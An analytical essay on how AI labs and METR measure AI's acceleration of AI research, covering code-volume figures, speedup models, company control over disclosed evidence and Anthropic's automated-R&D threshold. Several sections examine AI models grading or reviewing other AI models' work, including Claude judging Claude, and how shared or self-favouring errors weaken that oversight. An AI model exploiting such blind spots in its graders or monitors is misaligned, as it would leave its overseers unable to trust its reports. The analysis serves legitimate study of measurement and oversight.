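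OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a task list from Epoch AI. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and suggests that companies classify their usage logs this way. OpenAI found that all categories grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. This fits the view that people still set the direction, but OpenAI measured output in tokens, which could understate the agents' influence on planning. A decision about which experiment to run may take one sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of tokens.

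OpenAI's November sequel has sections on agent use, researchers' views, lines of code, experiments and an "OpenAI ECI". A single document from one company now covers at least three of the four families of indicator.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. An average success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks staff delegate. An agent given equal numbers of these two kinds of task would succeed 52 percent of the time. If 80 percent of its tasks were checks, the rate would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the model.

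### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the speed

In METR's July analysis of the eightfold figure, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if they produce that much more code. Kwa says that the conclusions are a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and that Claude checked the mathematics but a second person did not.

The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

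research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before they had AI. Suppose that AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and leaves the amount of other work unchanged. Research output then rises by

researcher speedup = *M*^β

With *M* at 8 and β at 0.5, the speedup is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, but was quite unsure of it. The speedup would be 2 if researchers spent a third of their time on code and 4 if they spent two-thirds.

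The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that researchers keep spending the same share of their time on code. They might spend less, because they soon have all the code they need and other work holds them up, or more, because coding has become their most productive work. Kwa allowed for this by using a more general function with an extra parameter, the elasticity of substitution. It is low when code is of little use without more of the other work, and high when one can easily replace the other.

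The answer hardly changed. If people spent less time coding, AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive for total output to rise eightfold, and it would have freed a lot of time for other work. If they spent more time coding, a smaller gain per hour would be enough. The last column below applies the same formulas to a hypothetical twentyfold increase in code.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour, if code is up 8 times | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup, if code is up 8 times | Researcher speedup, if code is up 20 times |
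|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 6.0 |

The estimates agree closely at 8 partly by luck. Kwa shows that the elasticity has almost no effect when *M* is close to e², or about 7.4. At 20 the estimates range from 3.4 to 6.0, so if the code count keeps growing, it will become a poorer guide to researcher speedup. Data on how Anthropic's staff divide their time would help identify the right elasticity, because each one implies a very different share of time spent coding.

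### What the extra code is worth

The derivation treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024, but AI models may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added more lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57 times as many). Adjusting by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 and the researcher speedup to 2.1. Kwa's version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

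Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from human to AI style can't account for most of the later growth. This is a good argument as long as the style of AI code stays the same. But Kwa also points out that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which would let it become more bloated.

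A correction for wordiness would also lower Claude's share of the code. In the example of 800 lines a day, Claude's 640 lines would shrink to about 350 if they were 1.83 times as long as necessary. The total would fall to about 510, and Claude's share would fall from 80 to 69 percent. A dashboard that listed the share and the output as separate indicators would contain the same error twice.

Some of the new code may do things that hardly matter. METR's staff have used AI to build a web interface for their long-running agents and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Anthropic describes more useful work from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have been done without Claude,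 so the fixes didn't save four years of human work.

Kwa's model accounts for each extra line of code being worth less than the one before. But it also assumes that people divide their time in whatever way most advances research. They may instead write code because it has become fun or because their employer encourages them to use AI. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to write too many. Kwa still expects poor use of time to become a bigger problem as AI makes coding faster.

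Kwa's central estimate is a researcher speedup of about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that a twofold speedup was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's rule would then give a speedup of about 1.6. Neither correction is extreme, and Anthropic could check both by having people review a random sample of its code from 2024 and 2026. Until it does, the eightfold figure is compatible with a speedup above or below two.

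### Does code output "line up" with staff impressions?

Anthropic writes that the eightfold increase in code "lines up with subjective impressions of large productivity increases", and cites the March poll in which the median researcher reported about four times as much output. But by Kwa's rule, eight times as much code means a fourfold speedup only if coding took up two-thirds of researchers' time, or if AI helped with their other work too. The eightfold figure also comes from the quarter after the poll. The figure for the quarter of the poll was 5.8, which implies a speedup of about 2.4 times if coding took half of researchers' time.

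The claim could hardly have failed, because nobody had said in advance which median answer the code count predicted. An answer of two or six would also have seemed to fit with eight times as much code. The agreement is weaker evidence because the two measures share several errors.

| Possible error | Effect on the code count | Effect on the staff poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes more lines for the same job | Too high | Too high if staff judge their output by the amount of code |
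| People do extra work of little value | Too high | Smaller, because the question covered only projects they would have done anyway |
| People code more because they enjoy it | Too high | Probably too high, since enjoyable work can seem productive |
| Staff misjudge how long work would take without AI | None | Probably too high |
| Occasional contributors stop coding | Too high | None |

The code count and the staff survey are each open to errors that wouldn't affect the other, such as a fault in the line counter or staff remembering their work too favorably. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that something large has changed in how Anthropic's engineers work. It is much weaker evidence about the value of the additional code, because staff who see several times as much code may reasonably conclude that they are getting several times as much done. The survey answers would then depend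 partly on the amount of code.

Kwa's estimate depends on staff impressions as well as on the count, so it doesn't settle the matter independently either. Kwa cites Anthropic's poll as a sign that AI helps with more than code, and uses METR's survey to argue against the possibility that AI speeds up only unimportant code.

### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

Anthropic also reports how often Claude Code succeeds at the tasks staff give it, because a line count doesn't measure whether the code works. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model grades the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

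A user who doesn't complain may be satisfied, or may not have noticed a mistake. If staff checked Claude's work less carefully as they came to trust it, they would make fewer corrections, and the success rate could rise even if the work was no better. Anthropic also cites a steady fall in how often staff correct Claude or take over from it, but less careful checking would lower that rate too. Anthropic could distinguish better work from less careful checking by having engineers re-examine some sessions that the judge had passed.

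Anthropic also used Claude as the grader in a test of research judgement. It found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour during an open-ended investigation, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview better 64 percent of the time.

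Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so 64 percent doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. Anthropic treats the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so even the 13-point rise is only moderately strong evidence of improvement.

To check for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one. The judge chose the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time, so it doesn't choose Claude's answer regardless of the alternative. But the check can't rule out a milder bias, because nobody knows how often the models had the better idea. If people would have preferred the models' suggestions 10 percent of the time, for example, the judge chose them about twice as often as it should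 have.

A judge that favored models similar to itself could distort the trend more than one that favored all Claude models equally. If the judge was a recent Claude model, it might have been more similar to Mythos Preview than to Opus 4.5, and some of the improvement could reflect that similarity.

Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before anyone can merge it. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code, and Claude may be worse at finding bugs in code it wrote itself, because whatever caused a mistake might also cause Claude to miss it. The code count also depends on this review, because only lines that pass it can be merged.

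### Graders at OpenAI and METR

OpenAI uses what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts sessions by outcome, to measure how often its coding agents succeed. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of various lengths, measured by the estimated time a person would take. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

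The published rates leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that of 100 tasks, the classifier marks 45 as successes, 25 as failures and 30 as uncertain. The published rate would be 45 out of 70, or 64 percent, but the true rate could be from 45 to 75 percent even if the classifier made no mistakes. A growing number of uncertain cases could also change the trend, particularly if failures are harder to recognise on complex work than on simple work.

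OpenAI said in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Frequent interventions are compatible with that definition, but they would be strong evidence against a claim that the agents could do the same work alone.

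METR studied its own staff's work with Claude Code and estimated speedups of between 1.5 and 13 times. The study gives more detail about how well its grader performed. METR collected 5,305 transcripts from seven participants. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the long ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, which it measured by counting ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

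To check the grader, METR compared its time estimates with 34 human ones. The model was usually within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. That is good for ranking tasks by length, but a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent error. If the model had doubled every human estimate, the correlation would have been perfect and every speedup twice as high as it should have been. In most of the 34 cases, the model gave a longer time than the person. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had worked on particular days, all their answers were below the model's central estimates.

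METR identified several likely causes. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It graded each session separately, so it could miss that somebody had later undone the work or started again. It also took a general software engineer as its baseline, whereas METR's staff are specialists who would have been quicker. These faults affect all seven people's results.

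The grader is also not fully independent of the code count. For one person, the number of lines committed each day accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in the model's time estimates. METR treats this as modest support for the estimates, but it had told the model to use the code changes when judging how long a task would take, so some of the correlation was built in. The instructions warned against looking only at quantity, but wordy code could still raise both the line count and the time estimates.

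### Do different models make the same mistakes?

METR used OpenAI's models to assess work done with Anthropic's agent, which avoids having a model judge its own output. How much this helps depends on whether models from different companies make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using thousands of questions. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance. Some wrong answers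 are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than chance. But models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own will accept any mistake it shares with the model it grades. Suppose the judge gets 80 percent of the questions right, including all of the 60 percent that the model gets right. Both are wrong on the remaining 20 percent. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the model will score 72 percent instead of 60. If the two swapped roles, the stronger model would also score 72 percent, instead of 80. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm, where judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger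 ones. An old judge can therefore hide progress by underrating newer, stronger models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time are both right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent by chance. If they actually match on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

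Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent to 41 percent). In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, using a judge from another company will protect less against shared errors as models improve.

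These experiments used older models and questions with definite answers. Judging a long coding session is a different task, and a judge that can run the code or see how the session ended has evidence that these judges lacked. Later work suggests that the problem persists in other kinds of grading, though its size varies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked medical answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher (out of eight) than other judges did. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation test, judges favoured models from their own maker by only 0.025 points on a five-point scale, and one judge accounted for most of that. Both studies compared AI judges with each other, so neither could detect a preference that all the judges shared.

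Comparison with people can reveal such a preference. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. A hundred people had answered each item, and Kohli took their majority view as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by the formula for the effective number of indicators. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and a more specialised kind of AI judge often differed from human ratings in the same cases.

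A company that wants a more reliable grader may gain more by choosing an accurate one than by choosing one from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a fraction *p* of false claims and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both will accept the same one with probability

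*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With one way of reading the models' internal states, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, switching from a same-family pair to a mixed pair would reduce the chance that both accept the same false claim from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce that chance to 4.2 percent. In the actual data, mixing families reduced it only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the models the benefit disappeared.

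Companies can check their graders' accuracy by having people score a random sample of the same sessions. The sample has to be fairly large. If a grader misgrades 10 percent of sessions, 34 human checks would measure that rate to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 to within about 3. The human scorers would also need enough time to test the work themselves, since a quick reading could miss the same mistakes the original user missed.

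## Company control over what outsiders see

Even if a company measures everything accurately, outsiders can get a distorted picture because the company decides what to publish. That choice can introduce a shared error into a set of otherwise accurate figures.

### How selection creates a shared error

Suppose that a company has six indicators of the same quantity, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of six such errors is 1.27 on average, the second highest 0.64 and the third highest 0.20. If the company publishes only the three highest readings, their average error is

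(1.27 + 0.64 + 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.7

All three published figures will be above the truth 66 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for three figures picked at random. Readers will often see three indicators that agree and are all too high, even though nobody made a mistake in measuring them.

Publishing more figures doesn't reduce their average error if they come from a larger pool. The best six of twelve have an average error of 0.75, and the best half of a very large pool has an average error of 0.8. If a company publishes only the best three of twelve, the average error rises to 1.18.

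The average of all six indicators has a mean squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.33 for the average of three random ones and 0.72 for the average of the top three. A reader who doesn't correct for the selection therefore learns only about as much from the top three as from 1.4 unselected indicators.

A reader who knew the rule could subtract 0.7 from the average. The remaining error would have a variance of 0.22, smaller than three randomly chosen figures would give, because the reader would also know that the three missing figures were lower than the published ones. But outsiders rarely know how many figures a company has or how it chose which to publish.

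The three lowest readings have an average error of −0.7. If the company showed the three highest to investors and the three lowest to a regulator, without altering any figures, the two audiences would get estimates 1.4 standard deviations apart.

Real indicators have different units, so nobody can sort them this neatly. A company is more likely to choose the ones that best support its message. Selection can also happen without that intention, as when Anthropic followed up only with staff whose survey answers implied more risk.

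A company would have much less room to choose what outsiders see if it committed in advance to a fixed set of measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a step toward this by proposing three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic chose these measures itself, but if it commits to publishing them whatever they show, it can't later drop the ones that look bad.

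### Who gains from high figures and who from low ones

Investors, customers and recruits take high figures as a sign that a company is ahead, so companies have an incentive to report them. Anthropic's incentive was unusually strong in the autumn of 2026, when it was preparing a public share offering that Chan and Huamani reported could be the largest ever.

Safety thresholds create the opposite incentive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its thresholds and sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists what the company plans to have finished by the time its models reach the threshold for automated AI research, including ambitious new security projects and logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to finishing the list. A company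 that isn't ready for a threshold, or that fears regulation, has a reason to prefer estimates that put the threshold some way off.

Other motives are harder to classify. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Evidence of rapid acceleration makes that argument more persuasive. Fear of helping competitors gives companies a reason to withhold detailed figures, whether high or low.

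So an outsider can't tell from incentives alone whether to correct a company's figures up or down. Incentives are still a reason to consider who a statement was meant for, and to give it more weight if that audience would not have wanted to hear it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates, and how much control the company keeps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

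Anthropic also gave METR measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) singles out the dates when models became available to most employees. These dates put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Someone who watches only public releases may not know that a better model is already helping to build its successor.

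Anthropic controlled the evidence. It had invited METR, supplied the data, and could decline individual requests and redact anything non-public. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not run its own tests on them. It could check the records for inconsistencies that might reveal an error in Anthropic's benchmark scores, but it could not repeat the measurements.

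METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This second problem is harder to fix, because every evaluator that depends on voluntary access faces the same pressure.

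There is some evidence that METR didn't simply find what it expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI progress to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

### How firm the AECI estimate is

The main public evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

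The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the full uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic is making nearly three years of progress in one year.

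When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its past progress look slower than it was and make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case adding the others' models could hide a real acceleration. Anthropic could help settle this by letting an outsider run its older and newer models on tests that no developer has seen.

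*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview, raises a different concern, that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its own index above what Epoch AI's independent tests would give. Both claims about tuning could be true, since a company might tune its models only a little for public benchmarks but heavily for its own.

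The baseline is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR warned that comparatively slow earlier progress at Anthropic could have inflated the estimate. If the company's normal pace was 20 percent faster than its measured pace in the earlier period, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to about 1.6-fold.

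It is also unclear whether progress sped up or only jumped once. This matters for forecasts because a single jump raises the average pace over the year but won't recur every year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several other trend lines. One that fitted quite well combined a jump when the first Mythos model arrived with progress 1.63 times as fast afterward as before.

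Anthropic's unreleased models make it harder to argue that there was only a jump, and dprkay agreed that METR had rebutted that argument. But dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less evidence about the trend than two separately trained models would. Their scores differed from their public counterparts' by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

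AECI could also be too low, because a general index can miss progress in a model that a company has built specifically for research. Model 2, one of the unreleased models, is for internal use only. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August risk report, it is just 1.5 AECI points ahead. But on CoBench, which tests whether models can diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 the broad skills that raise an AECI score.

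CoBench also has a selection effect, because Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. This puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage in comparisons with later models. It scored 54.8 percent on the remaining problems, 8 points below Model 2, and that gap may overstate the improvement. The comparison between Model 2 and Mythos 5 is less affected because Anthropic used neither model to choose the problems.

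METR's overall judgement, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, relied on more than AECI. The judgement was not unanimous, and METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite the wide range. That seems right if the claim is only that progress has sped up. The evidence is much weaker for any particular figure, which is what would be needed to judge whether a threshold of exactly 2 has been reached.

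### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But it had no decisive evidence for its guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

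The 80 percent applies to the increase in pace. If progress is twice as fast as before, the increase equals the earlier pace, and AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase. If the contributions simply add, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, and the other factors alone 1.2 times as fast. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have made progress only 1.32 times as fast.

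The guess also applies only to October 2026. METR thought factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, so an average over the whole year would give AI a smaller share.

METR understood that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. So the 80 percent mostly reflects people working faster with AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

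### What Anthropic redacted and why

METR could publish its main conclusions freely and included a table showing which evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that the redactions included the reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI.

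METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. This protects against hidden selection because readers know that the public evidence is incomplete, but they still can't tell how the missing evidence would have changed their own estimate.

After seeing all the evidence, METR judged the figure to be about 2, close to the 1.9 from the published index. So the hidden evidence apparently didn't support a very different number, though it may explain why most of the team stayed near 2 when another reasonable analysis gave 1.4. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it.

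Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that might help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might teach rivals how to speed up their research.

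Anthropic's explanation is plausible. An estimate of how much a training method helps could tell a competitor which methods to try, and speeding up competitors would defeat the purpose of Amodei's call to slow down. But a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

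Anthropic formally had more power over METR's earlier review of a different part of the August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. However, that review relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The later assessment drew on far more sensitive material, so more of it was likely to be redacted. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been.

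Midway through the project, Anthropic also cancelled one of METR's planned checks, on how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so the cancellation can't have been a response to an unwelcome finding by METR, although Anthropic already had access to its own figures. This division is one of the three measures that Anthropic proposed to publish, and a completed check would have given readers an outside view of it.

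Outsiders can learn from a cancelled check only if they know it was planned. If METR had not disclosed the plan, its report would have looked complete on a subject METR had never examined.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Much of what outsiders see can depend on a company's own summary. For example, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated that research was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI.

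Brinsa describes the private version, which METR read, as less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

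The public statement accurately described the central estimate. But if the 1.97 had about the same proportional uncertainty as the AECI estimate, there would be a 46 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but "not yet" would still not be a good summary. The survey of 16 staff had a similar flaw, because its lowest answer, "below 50 percent", could mean a probability near zero or one just under 50 percent.

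According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR (2026) had similarly accepted the February report's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Readers of the public report also disagreed about what it showed. The essay *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that capabilities grew faster than linearly even though Anthropic said it had not doubled the pace. Mowshowitz looked at the company's AECI chart, which showed the Opus models on the old trend and the Mythos models several months ahead of it, and found it hard to reconcile with any substantial acceleration from AI. Anthropic believed AI had not caused the Mythos jump. The private estimate would have helped both readers because it showed how close the company thought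 it was to doubling the pace.

The report covered the situation on 15 July, and METR's review came out sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic made more progress in those sixteen weeks than it would previously have made in seven months. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, could have asked for an external review of the report but had not done so when the report was published. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least ask for one next time.

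### Anthropic's threshold and its stock-market filing

The factor of 2 matters because of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Cotra describes two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

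Anthropic treats the threshold as a possible early warning of a feedback loop that, within a year, would have an effect like multiplying computing power by a thousand to ten billion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among its policy changes since the previous report, so the company controls both the definition of the threshold and most of the evidence about whether it has crossed it.

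In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Main readers | Statement about the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Public and governments | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
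| August | Anthropic's private version | Its own staff, later METR | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| Early November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | Investors | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Public | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

All four statements are compatible with a true figure close to 2, and the pace may have risen between July and November. The two that Anthropic wrote for outsiders both put the figure below the threshold, but one suggests that the company is still well short of it and the other that it has almost reached it. Incentives could explain the difference in tone. A company that includes a warning in a filing protects itself from later claims that it hid a risk, and also tells investors that its technology is powerful. The three months between the two statements could explain the difference just as well.

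Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how one reads it. Cotra's reading requires total progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause, and METR's central estimates meet both conditions. But the risk report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes a doubling "attributable to automation of AI R&D". If that means AI alone has to double the pace, METR's 80 percent falls short, because it gives a factor of 1.8.

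The speedup also depends on the baseline. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had an earlier, faster stretch that counts as sustained, the ratio under the policy is lower than METR's. Without revealing secret data, Anthropic could say which baseline it uses and how it counts acceleration that has several causes.

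### Where Cotra's tenfold speedup comes from

Cotra estimates that a doubled pace would require AI to speed up researchers' labour by perhaps ten times. Cotra supports the finding that the pace has doubled by saying this estimate "lines up surprisingly well" with the roughly 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. If the two figures were independent, their agreement would be useful evidence that both were about right.

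Two formulas reproduce the main steps of Cotra's calculation. Let *A* be the overall acceleration and *f* the share of normal progress that comes from better methods, as opposed to more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

*m* = 1 + (*A* − 1)/*f*

If *A* is 2, this is 2.5 when better methods normally provide two-thirds of progress and 3 when they provide half. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.

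If labour enters the search for better methods with an exponent of λ, and the supply of computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, the required labour speedup is

*L* = *m*^(1/λ)

Cotra sets λ at one-half, which gives the range of 4 to 9. The final step, to about 10, allows for easy ideas running out sooner. Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

The table applies these formulas to METR's different estimates, with *f* at two-thirds and λ at one-half. It leaves out the final step.

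| Acceleration | Source of the estimate | Required speedup of methods | Required speedup of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | METR's main AECI estimate | 2.35 | 5.5 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgement | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 3.85 | 14.8 |

The choice of AECI analysis can therefore change the required labour speedup more than tenfold. The exponent also has a large effect. Redwood Research considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible in its own formula. Over that range, doubling progress would require a labour speedup of between 3.7 and 21.

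If AI is responsible for only 80 percent of a doubling, it has to account for an acceleration of 1.8, and the labour speedup before the final step is 4.8 instead of 6.3.

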